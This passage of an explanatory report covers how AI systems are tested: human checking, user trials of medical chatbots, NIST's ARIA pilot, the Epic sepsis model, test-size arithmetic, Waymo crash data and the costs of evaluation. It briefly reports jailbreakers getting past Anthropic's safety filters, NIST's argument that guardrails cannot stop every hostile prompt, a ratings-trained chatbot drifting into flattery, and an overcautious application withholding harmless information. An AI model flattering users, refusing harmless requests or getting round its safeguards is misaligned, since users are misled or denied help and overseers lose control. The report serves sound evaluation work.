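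The setting can also make an assessment easier. Changi General Hospital's tool summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up checks for each patient. The medical guideline for these checks is a fixed decision tree, so the tester, Softserve, could use ordinary code instead of a model judge to work out the right recommendation from the extracted facts.

The pilot has clear limits as evidence. The participants volunteered, most tests used only a few hundred cases, and the foundation did not seek access to the results. The pilot therefore shows what these organisations worried about, but not whether their products were good or whether the chosen metrics predicted real failures. The foundation's counts also conflict. Its table lists 14 products tested using human review and 13 using model judges, while its text reverses the numbers.

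### Human checking as part of the system

In 12 of the 17 products, a person was involved before the output took effect. The assessor then needs to know how many errors remain after the person has checked the work. If the system is wrong in a share e of cases, the checker corrects a share c of its errors, and the checker wrongly changes a share w of its correct answers, then

remaining errors = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w.

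Suppose a doctor corrects 60% of a tool's errors but also changes 5% of its correct answers to wrong ones. If the tool is wrong 10% of the time, the doctor's checking lowers the error rate to 8.5%, but if the tool is wrong 2% of the time, the same checking raises it to 5.7%. A hospital therefore cannot assume that adding a doctor makes a product safer, or that a doctor who improved an old tool's results will also improve those of a more accurate tool.

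*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which AI assistance did not help radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI alone did better than the radiologists, whether or not they used it.

To measure c, assessors can show people a mix of right and wrong outputs without saying which are which. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes a study of 46 doctors who assess skin conditions. Each completed 16 rounds with a language model's help. In some rounds the model's answer and citations were incorrect, which the study invitation did not disclose. The doctors' accuracy rose with the model's help, but they also relied on it when it was wrong, which the average gain alone would not have shown.

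In a test of whether people catch a system's mistakes, the wrong outputs have to be fairly rare, because a doctor who finds a mistake in every second answer will probably start checking more carefully. The checkers also need the same workload as in their real jobs. Once a product is in use, AI Verify Foundation suggests looking at where people ignore or overrule it. This takes little effort and can reveal weaknesses, but it misses the errors that people accept.

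### When members of the public use a model

Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults without medical training to test whether language models help the public decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

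The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models chose the right response 56.3% of the time. Participants who used the models did so less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group. The difference was much larger for naming a relevant condition:

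| Stage | Share of cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% on average |
| Mentioned in the conversation with the participant | 65.7% to 73.2%, depending on the model |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the participants with a model.

The table shows two separate losses. First, the models did worse in conversation, partly because participants left things out. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 9 of those the participant never added more symptoms. Second, participants often failed to pick out the good suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were relevant. The models were also inconsistent.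 When two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Two cheaper procedures would have missed most of this. The team tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions while its users scored under 20% on the corresponding scenario. The team also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

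The study is limited because its participants read about symptoms instead of having them, and because its models date from 2024. Newer models contain more medical knowledge, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether this will help real users or only widen the gap.

Later studies have tested related questions but have not repeated this trial on newer models. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 medical students. Students with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. Medical training may have helped the students describe the cases and judge the model's suggestions, but the cases also differed from those in Bean and colleagues' trial, so comparing the two trials cannot isolate the effect of training.

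*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), a response to a different study of medical advice, argues that some apparent failures come from the format of a test. Six recent models assessed how urgently patients needed care. On the same naturally worded cases, they were right 78.7% of the time when they answered freely and 84.4% when they had to choose a letter. This objection applies less to the study by Bean and colleagues, who asked the models and the participants the same two questions.

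*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) proposes testing models at an earlier stage, before anyone has turned the patient's vague worry into a clear case. Its measures include whether a model asks the key questions before giving advice and whether it corrects a patient's unsafe plan. Assessors could use these measures to find out why users fail, but they would still need trials with people to find out how often.

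The same gap between test scores and practical help matters for dangerous abilities. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) is an uplift study, a trial that compares what people achieve with and without an AI system. Novices did laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often suggested the wrong materials for copying DNA. Novices with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate as novices without them. A model's score on biology questions could therefore overstate how much it helps a beginner with this kind of work.

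### What three layers of testing revealed

User trials and fixed tests can disagree in either direction, as they did in ARIA 0.1, a NIST pilot. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot's three scenarios and the seven applications, from five organisations, that took part. In TV Spoilers, the application had to discuss a series without giving away the plot. In Meal Planner, it had to respect the user's diet, and in Pathfinder, give accurate travel information. These harmless tasks stood in for more serious ones. Keeping a plot secret, for example, resembles protecting private or dangerous information.

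NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three layers of testing. Model testing used fixed prompts to confirm that an application could do what its developer claimed. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used it much as they would in ordinary life. Human annotators then judged the conversations, and the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires.

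NIST (2025) converted the answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse, and published them for three applications:

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Each row has a different application and task, so the scores cannot be used to rank the applications. Comparing scores within a row shows what an assessor would have missed by using only one layer.

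The travel application looked almost faultless when tested with fixed prompts. It scored 0 for outdated information, the best possible result. Annotators found outdated information in longer conversations with people, and the score rose to 3.18 in red teaming and 2.81 in field testing.

Red teaming was better than ordinary use at exposing rule violations. Annotators' scores for rule violations were higher in red teaming than in field testing for all three applications, with the largest difference for TV Spoilers (5.40 in red teaming and 3.26 in field testing).

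Users disliked the TV application in field testing. They gave it a risk score of 5 for being unhelpful, incomplete and unsatisfying, but 0 for revealing spoilers. The annotators still found rule violations there. This may be because the rules also forbade withholding harmless information, so an overcautious answer could annoy the user and break a rule without spoiling anything. It may also be because people who haven't seen a series cannot always recognise a spoiler.

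By contrast, the meal planner did badly on fixed prompts, but its users were fairly satisfied. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) suggests that users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, that the application may have struggled with single automated prompts, or that the prompts may not have resembled real use. The last two explanations are plausible because five of the eight prompts began as if they continued a conversation, for example with "Actually, this is what I meant".

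The result also depended on how NIST combined the layers. It used the worst of the three scores as the overall result, so the meal planner's 6.30 came entirely from a few fixed prompts. Using the worst score is cautious when each layer is reliable, but the samples here were small. Greenberg and colleagues report 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. Some of the annotation is also doubtful. In field testing, all three applications scored 7.41 or 7.42 for superfluous information, which would be unlikely if the score reflected differences between them.

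### Operating conditions and the Epic sepsis model

A system's operating conditions are the places, inputs and circumstances in which it is meant to work. A driverless taxi company might run its cars only on mapped streets in one city, and only when it isn't snowing. An assessor has to measure how safely the cars drive within these limits. The assessor also has to find out whether a car detects that it has left them, for instance when snow starts during a trip, and what it does then. The company can improve its safety record by narrowing the limits, so the assessor should also report what share of the trips people want falls within them.

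A model for predicting sepsis shows how much the setting can matter. Epic, a US company that supplies hospital record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It regularly scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 27,697 patients and found an AUROC of 0.63 (guessing gives 0.5), much worse than Epic had reported.

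Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes. One of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but the team considered billing codes too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

The model's performance also depended on the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the first version with results from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Sepsis may be harder to tell apart from these patients' other problems.

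In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each health system can tune on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. This is a clear improvement and broadly matches Epic's own reported results for the new version.

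A hospital could not copy another hospital's alarm threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed to raise an alarm at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare could set the threshold at 37. At these thresholds, between 13% and 26% of the patients who set off an alarm had sepsis, partly because sepsis is rare.

The model also has an operating condition that is easy to overlook. During a patient's first hour, it gives reliable scores only if a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one, as Epic recommends. They made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% in Michigan. If a hospital wants to know what share of all its sepsis cases the model catches, it has to count these patients as missed:

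- Emory: 60% × (1 − 0.098) = 54%
- Michigan: 60% × (1 − 0.301) = 42%

Staff may already have suspected sepsis in many of these patients, so the practical loss could be smaller. But a hospital that takes longer to process blood tests will benefit less from the same model, and it can check this by measuring how long its own laboratory takes.

Results can differ within one health system too. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) covers 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system. The model's AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

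A sepsis model's measured performance can depend on which official definition of sepsis is used. For one model, tested on the same patients over whole hospital visits, the AUROC was 0.94 under the definition used for hospital quality reports, 0.89 under the one most common in research, and 0.85 under the one used for public health statistics. A buyer who sees one vendor report 0.94 and another 0.89 should therefore check that both used the same definition.

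A hospital may care most about cases that its staff have not yet noticed. Ordering a lactic acid test is a common sign that staff suspect sepsis. When Dutta and colleagues used only predictions made before that order, the AUROC under the research definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Wong and colleagues found much smaller drops when they compared the model with several signs of suspicion, so a hospital should measure the drop for its own staff.

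### Changes after release

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that assessment still happens almost entirely before release, with little provision for observing systems in use. Changes in the people a system serves, its users' behaviour, its software and what it learns each deserve a separate check.

If a hospital opens a cancer unit, its sepsis model may become less accurate, judging by the earlier results for cancer patients. Dutta and colleagues calculated the model's accuracy every week and found no such drift, but the study lasted less than six months.

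The system can also change what staff do, which can distort its measured accuracy in two ways. Suppose 100 patients set off an alarm and 25 of them would develop sepsis without early treatment. If the alarms lead staff to prevent 10 of these cases, an assessor will count only 15 true alarms, and preventing sepsis will have lowered the system's measured precision from 25% to 15%. Measured precision can also be too high when the definition of sepsis depends on treatment. The definition that Wong and colleagues used requires a laboratory culture and antibiotics. If an alarm prompts staff to order both for a doubtful case, the patient may count as having sepsis and the alarm as correct.

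Wong and colleagues think this second effect was small, because recorded sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new version arrived and staff had already been receiving alarms from the old one. Hospitals can avoid both effects by running a silent trial, as Dutta and colleagues did, in which the model scores real patients but staff don't see the scores. But a silent trial can't show whether the alarms help patients, so hospitals also need to study what happens once staff receive them.

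Silent running is useful for software updates too. The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study kept calculating the old version's scores in the background after they switched, so the team could compare both versions on the same patients. An assessor should also compare the versions case by case. If the old version gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and the new one gets 930, the update may have fixed 60 errors and introduced 30 new ones. Staff who have learned where the old version goes wrong may not look for the new errors. The hospital can list these 30 cases and warn staff about them before it switches.

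Some systems keep learning from their users, so they can change without a new release. (Medical devices that change after approval have their own rules.) A chatbot that learns from users' ratings may learn to tell people what they want to hear. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that such flattery can raise satisfaction while making a system less reliable, so its operator cannot use the same ratings to check whether the system is learning well. The operator can instead keep a set of test questions out of the learning process, run them on a schedule, and save earlier versions of the system to restore if the answers get worse.

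## How much evidence is needed, and what does it cost?

When a hospital reruns a set of test questions on a schedule, the number of questions it needs depends on how often it can tolerate a failure. Fifty questions will almost certainly reveal a fault that affects one answer in ten, but will almost certainly miss a fault that affects one in 10,000.

### From tolerable risk to the size of a test

Suppose a hospital's tool writes 50,000 summaries a year, and the hospital will accept at most 50 with a dangerous error. The tolerable failure rate is then 1 in 1,000. If the tool fails with probability p on each independent trial, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually want this chance to be 5% or less for a tool that is not good enough, so they solve

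(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The hospital therefore needs 3,000 trials without a failure to show a rate below 1 in 1,000, and would need 3 million to show one below 1 in a million. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the hospital would need about 4,700 trials to show a rate below 1 in 1,000.

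A good system can easily fail such a test. A tool with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000 fails half as often as the hospital allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. To have a fair chance of showing that the tool is good enough, its developer would need a larger test that allows a few failures.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, that the system stays the same, and that the testers notice every failure. Chatbots strain all four assumptions. Testers often produce 3,000 questions by rewording 300 questions ten times each, and a model that gets one version wrong will probably get others wrong too. If the correlation between versions of the same question is 0.5, the effective number of trials is

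3,000 ÷ [1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5] = 545,

so a perfect result shows only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 180. If a model judge grades the answers and misses a fifth of the failures, the limit rises by another quarter.

Attackers look for the inputs most likely to work, and they can try again. If a filter fails on one hostile attempt in 1,000, independently each time, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Agents are also harder to test because each trial can take hours. Testers can't get a larger sample by counting each step as a separate trial, because one early mistake can affect all the steps after it.

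### How safe are driverless taxis?

The best-known calculation of this kind, by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the US research organisation RAND in 2016, starts from the US rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars do no worse, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

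Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has now driven almost that far, with a total of 271 million miles according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). But its cars have been in fatal crashes, so the formula for a record without deaths does not apply. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo did not cause that crash, but RAND's calculation includes deaths regardless of fault.

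At the fatality rate RAND used, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles. A self-driving fleet as dangerous as the average human driver would still have a 21% chance of one death or none over that distance. Death counts therefore can't yet show how much safer the cars are, and assessors learn more from injuries, which are far more common.

Waymo reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 1,026 expected crashes and 185 actual ones. With that many crashes, and allowing only for chance, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 85%. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports a larger reduction for serious crashes, but these are rarer, so chance affects that figure more.

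TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports a separate comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million driverless miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers. That implies about 64 Waymo crashes, so the true reduction could plausibly be from 60% to 76%, even if the human rate is exact.

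An independent study that also finds a large reduction makes it much less likely that Waymo's figures merely reflect favourable counting. The remaining doubts mostly concern the comparison group. Human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported, which makes them look safer than they are. But they also drive older cars, often in places and weather that a taxi company can avoid, which makes them look worse by comparison. Hughes (2026) objects in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers.

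The results also differ by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives the reductions in the IIHS study as 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports Austin as the exception to the good overall result. An overall figure therefore depends on where the cars drive. If human drivers crashed equally often in Phoenix and San Francisco, a company with 80% of its miles in Phoenix and the rest in San Francisco would report a reduction of 68%. If the shares were reversed, it would report 43%, even though its crash rate in each city was the same.

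Miles driven before a software change are weaker evidence of safety after it, because an update can introduce new faults. Crash statistics also miss some harms. *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (Yarin and Anand, 2026) points out that a ride can go badly wrong without a collision. For example, a taxi might drop a passenger beside a fast road at night. Yarin and Anand, who built safety systems at the ride-hailing company Lyft, want the industry to also consider the safety of riders and of the people a car passes.

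### What five procedures cost

Few assessors publish what they spend, but some figures are available for five common procedures. Artificial Analysis published the cost of running OpenAI's o1 through its benchmarks in 2025. Researchers led from Princeton University published the cost of running their *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). Anthropic described a search for ways past a set of safety filters. The other two procedures are the laboratory trial with novices and Dutta and colleagues' silent trial of a sepsis model, both discussed above.

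| Procedure | Size of the example | Resources used |
|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmark | One model, seven benchmarks | $2,767 in model fees |
| Large agent evaluation | 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks | About $40,000 |
| Expert red teaming | One set of filters | 183 people, over 3,000 hours |
| Uplift study | Laboratory tasks with and without AI | 153 novices, June to August 2025 |
| Field trial | One sepsis model in one hospital system | 198,494 hospital visits, under six months |

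The first two figures leave out the work of writing the tasks and checking the answers. Fees vary greatly between models. Testing GPT-4o on the same seven benchmarks cost only $109 because, unlike o1, it does not write out long reasoning before it answers. Testers can sometimes learn more from answers they have already paid for. NIST used results from 22 language models to show that a more detailed statistical analysis can often measure the uncertainty of benchmark scores more precisely.

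The agent runs cost about $1.84 each. At that price, 3,000 runs cost $5,500 and 3 million cost $5.5 million. Repeated runs are therefore an affordable way to test for failures that happen once in 1,000 runs, but most organisations could not afford to test this way for failures that happen once in a million. Longer tasks can cost far more per run.

The main expense in red teaming is skilled people. At an assumed $100 an hour, the 3,000 hours in Anthropic's exercise would cost $300,000. No participant found a single method that made the model answer all ten forbidden questions. But when Anthropic invited the public to attack a later version in February 2025, four people got past all eight levels of the challenge within a week. The results don't contradict each other, because the versions differed, but they show that a long, unsuccessful search can guarantee little.

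### How an uplift study works

An uplift study measures how much an AI system helps people do a task, whereas a benchmark tests the system alone. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that test AI, defines uplift relative to a "status quo", such as internet access. Researchers recruit people who resemble the users of interest and randomly assign some of them to work with the AI system. Everyone gets the same tasks and the same amount of time, and graders mark the results without knowing who had the system. The uplift is the difference or ratio between the two groups' success rates.

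Such trials need many people when success is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 10% to 20%, researchers need about 200 people in each group. For a rise from 5% to 10%, they need about 430.

The laboratory trial had about 76 novices in each group. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five with the internet alone (6.6%) completed the main sequence of tasks. Numbers this small are consistent with either a considerable benefit or a considerable handicap from the models. When the researchers combined the individual tasks, they estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

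Uplift results also go out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reread the participants' transcripts and found that the 2025 models had often given incorrect advice. A 2026 model recommended the correct DNA fragments and assembly method where an older one had recommended the wrong ones. So the novices' lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle, and the trial is weak evidence that current models would help as little. Checking a new model's advice against old transcripts costs much less than a new trial, but researchers still need human participants to find out whether novices can follow better advice.

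Researchers can use fewer participants if they randomly assign tasks instead of people. In 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on about half. METR paid them $150 an hour, or roughly $74,000 in total at about two hours per task. The programmers believed afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Those tools are now outdated, so the slowdown may not apply to current ones. The programmers' misjudgment is still a good reason not to replace a trial with a survey.

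There is little settled guidance on uplift studies. In November 2026, NIST released a draft, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* ("SI" is the agency's new term for AI). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22 February 2027, so the practices may change. Keeping the comparison group free of AI is difficult because ordinary search engines now include AI-written answers. If some people in that group use a system similar to the one being tested, the measured uplift will be too small.

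### Keeping test data secret

A large test is of little use if the model has already seen the answers. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, launched in July 2026, addresses this by keeping the data away from developers. A data provider, such as a hospital, submits a data set that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. Developers submit their models, and NIST runs them in a closed environment. The data provider learns how leading models perform on its task, and the developers see how their models compare with competitors' on identical data.

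NIST plans to publish each test result with the model's name, the metric, the score and a measure of uncertainty. The programme started with three tests and results from one model, so it is still too small to help most buyers, but NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tests.

Keeping a test secret also creates problems. Outsiders can't check a hidden answer key for mistakes, which the reviews of agent benchmarks found to be common. Developers can also spoil a hidden test by using it too often, so the organisers should limit the number of attempts and replace old questions. Either the data owner has to trust the developer with the data, or the developer has to trust the tester with the model. In March 2026, NIST (2026) announced a collaboration on evaluations that meet the requirements of both developers and data owners.

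### Simulation and synthetic cases

Simulation is most useful for situations that are rare but easy to describe. If a child runs in front of a taxi on one trip in 100,000, a company would need years to collect 300 such events on the road, but it can simulate them in an afternoon. If the taxi avoids the child in all 300 independent simulations, its failure rate in that situation is below 1%. Multiplying the two rates gives fewer than one such collision in 10 million trips. To show this by driving, the company would need about 30 million trips.

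This saving depends on two facts that the simulator cannot supply: how often children run into the road, and whether the simulated taxi behaves like the real one. The company needs traffic records for the first and trials on a closed track for the second. It can then correct the simulation:

corrected failure rate = rate in all simulations + (rate on the track − rate in matching simulations).

For example, a company might find a failure rate of 2% in 100,000 simulations of difficult situations. It then recreates 500 of those situations on a track, where the system fails 4% of the time, compared with 2.5% in the matching simulations. Adding the difference of 1.5 percentage points to the original 2% gives a corrected rate of 3.5%, which is a sound estimate if the 500 were chosen at random. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from those 500 pairs, so running another million simulations would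 barely reduce it.

Other substitutes need different checks.

| Substitute | Check it against |
|---|---|
| Simulated roads | Track trials, and crashes and near misses on real roads |
| Synthetic documents or questions | A random sample of real ones, including messy and incomplete ones |
| Simulated users | What real people do in a small trial |
| Frequent minor events, such as hard braking | Whether versions with more of them also have more serious crashes |

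The check can fail badly, as it did in Bean and colleagues' trial, where simulated patients did far better than real people. Synthetic cases also tend to leave out whatever their makers did not think of. Patient reports written by a language model may all be neat, for example, while a hospital's real reports include scanned faxes with half a page missing.

### What NIST's security proof shows

In June 2026, NIST announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails (rules and filters that block forbidden requests) can withstand every hostile prompt. The proof, by NIST's Apostol Vassilev, extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. If the proof is correct, no amount of testing can certify a system as permanently secure.

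Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, treats a guardrail as a checker that accepts a statement only if it has a valid proof. He first assumes prompts of unlimited length and unlimited computing power. The argument then concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits", where x is a prompt that the policy forbids:

1. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, but infinitely many forbidden prompts, so the statement is true of infinitely many prompts.
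2. Suppose the checker could prove it for one of them. A program could search through all possible proofs until it found that one, and then output x.
3. This program needs a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ n bits to store n. For a million, that is only 20 bits, so when n is large enough, the program is shorter than n.
4. A program shorter than n bits has then output x, which contradicts the statement. The checker therefore cannot prove any of these statements, although infinitely many are true.

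The statement the checker can't prove is about the length of programs, not about whether the prompt is harmful. Vassilev's step from one to the other is an interpretation. A filter can block a prompt without proving anything about it. For example, a filter that blocked every prompt would stop all the hostile ones, though it would be useless.

Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which accept prompts of limited length. In one of its two cases, short programs can produce every forbidden prompt, so the statement about x is false and the checker's failure to prove it does not reveal a weakness.

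The theorem also gives no estimate of how many successful attacks exist or how long they take to find, so an assessor can't use it to decide how large a test should be. NIST draws practical advice from it: red team constantly, update the system after each new attack, and prepare to recover quickly. The aim is to make a successful attack cost more than attackers can spend. This advice is sound even without the theorem, because attackers have repeatedly broken guardrails that had passed earlier tests. An assessor can help by reporting how many hours skilled people needed to break the system, and a buyer should budget for looking for new attacks every year.

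### Who can afford enough evidence?

A small clinic usually cannot afford to test for rare failures by itself. If a doctor's time costs $120 an hour and checking a summary against the patient's reports takes five minutes, checking 3,000 summaries takes 250 hours and costs $30,000. Checking 3 million would cost $30 million. A supplier serving 600 such clinics could run the 3,000-summary test once, at a cost of $50 per clinic.

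The clinic can reuse the supplier's results if they concern the same version of the product, with the same settings, on similar patients and documents, so it needs a precise description of what the supplier tested. According to CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation*, NIST has drafted templates for describing models and data sets, partly to help organisations with limited resources. Buyers can also share the work of testing. NIST has agreed to support AI evaluation at the purchasing stage for USAi, a US government programme. This could save agencies from repeating the same tests.

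The clinic still has to test whatever differs locally, such as its report formats and its staff's checking habits. A small test can detect a large problem. If a doctor checks 60 randomly chosen summaries from the clinic's own patients and finds no dangerous errors, the rate of dangerous errors is below about 5% with 95% confidence. This check takes five hours. It would probably show if the tool could not read the clinic's scanned reports, but it cannot confirm the supplier's claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000.

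When neither the clinic nor its supplier can show that failures are rare enough, the clinic can choose a use where it can tolerate more failures. It might let the tool draft appointment letters, where a phone call is usually enough to correct a mistake, and leave medication lists to its staff.

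## How do laws and standards decide which tests apply?

Many laws set requirements according to what a system is for, so a clinic's legal duties may change when it switches a tool from summarising medication lists to summarising appointment letters. Other rules depend on the data a system processes, how its developers built it, or how much computing power they used to train it. If people cannot reliably identify the characteristic a rule uses, some systems will get the wrong tests.

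### The OECD's five dimensions

The OECD's *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022) describes systems along five dimensions. Each dimension affects how a system should be assessed, though the framework doesn't prescribe tests.

| Dimension | Typical questions | Possible consequence for testing |
|---|---|---|
| People & Planet | Whom does the system affect, and can they opt out? | Separate error rates for each affected group |
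| Economic Context | Would a failure disrupt an essential service? | Trials of what happens when the system stops working |
| Data & Input | Do the data identify people? | Attempts to extract personal details |
| AI Model | Did people write its rules, or did it learn from data? | Proofs for some written rules, samples for learned behaviour |
| Task & Output | How far does the system act without a person? | Tests of whether people can control it in time |

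The last dimension includes four levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the system only produces output, which a person uses or ignores. A system with low autonomy acts only if a person agrees, one with medium autonomy acts unless a person vetoes the action, and one with high autonomy acts without human involvement. If a programmer goes to lunch, a low-autonomy coding agent waits for approval, while a medium-autonomy agent goes ahead. An assessor of the medium-autonomy agent therefore needs to measure how much time programmers have to object and how often they notice a bad action in time.

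The framework works best for specific applications. The OECD points out that facial recognition can secure a smartphone but threaten people's rights in other uses, so an assessor who knows only the technology cannot complete the classification.

### How consistently people sort AI systems

In *Classifying AI Systems*, Aiken (2021) tested a draft of the OECD framework and three simpler frameworks. In late 2020, 361 people in the US, recruited through a website for small paid tasks, read short descriptions of AI systems and classified them, producing 1,831 classifications. Aiken counted an attribute of a system as consistently classified if at least 65% of people chose the same answer, and as accurately classified if at least 65% chose the experts' answer.

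The version of the OECD draft in the test had nine attributes, which people applied to seven systems. They classified 51% of the resulting 63 items consistently and 48% accurately. Results for six of the attributes show a clear pattern:

| Attribute | Systems classified accurately, out of seven |
|---|---|
| Type of user | 5 |
| Industrial sector | 4 |
| How the system collects data | 3 |
| Structure of the data | 2 |
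| How the model learned | 1 |
| Autonomy | 0 |

People were better at answering questions about where a system is used than about how it works. Sometimes most of them agreed on a wrong answer. For a tool that predicts interactions between drugs, 76% chose medium autonomy, but the experts had chosen low autonomy.

Better wording helped somewhat. One of the simpler frameworks replaced "high", "medium" and "low" autonomy with "action", "decision" and "perception", which describe what the system can do without a person. Its users correctly identified, on average, 48% of autonomy levels and 73% of impact levels. In a separate comparison, people classified systems more accurately when they had a one-page summary of the framework.

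The participants were members of the public who had only a few sentences about each system, so a developer with full technical documents should do better. But expertise may not solve the whole problem. Eleven US government employees got 58% of their answers right, compared with 52% for the public, though eleven people are too few to support a firm conclusion. The experts who supplied the correct answers also disagreed on some of them.

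The OECD ran a similar survey during a public consultation in June 2021. It received more than 850 responses, of which only 151 were complete. The survey measured how much respondents agreed, but not whether their answers were correct. Average agreement was 85% on whether personal data were identifiable, 56% on autonomy and 52% on the quality of the data.

These percentages are hard to compare because the questions had different numbers of possible answers. With k answers, the most common one must get at least 1/k of the responses. A fairer comparison uses

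(agreement − 1/k) ÷ (1 − 1/k).

Agreement was 66% on the data's format, which had two possible answers, and 60% on its structure, which had three. The formula, which corrects for chance agreement, gives 0.32 for format and 0.40 for structure, so people agreed more about structure.

Some questions in the OECD's draft had no obvious answer. According to notes on the draft (OECD, 2021), a self-driving public shuttle could belong to transport or public administration, and a shop's recruitment tool could belong to retail or administrative services. For a search engine, the "input" could be the words a user types or the pages the engine searches. After the consultation, the OECD reworded several questions and marked some technical criteria as applying only where objective and consistent information is available.

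Misclassifying a system matters more when a law sets tests for each category. Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems are high-risk, and officials correctly classify 90% of the high-risk systems and 90% of the rest. They will send 90 high-risk systems for a full assessment and miss 10. They will also send 90 systems that don't need one, so half of the full assessments will be unnecessary.

### The EU AI Act: sorting by use

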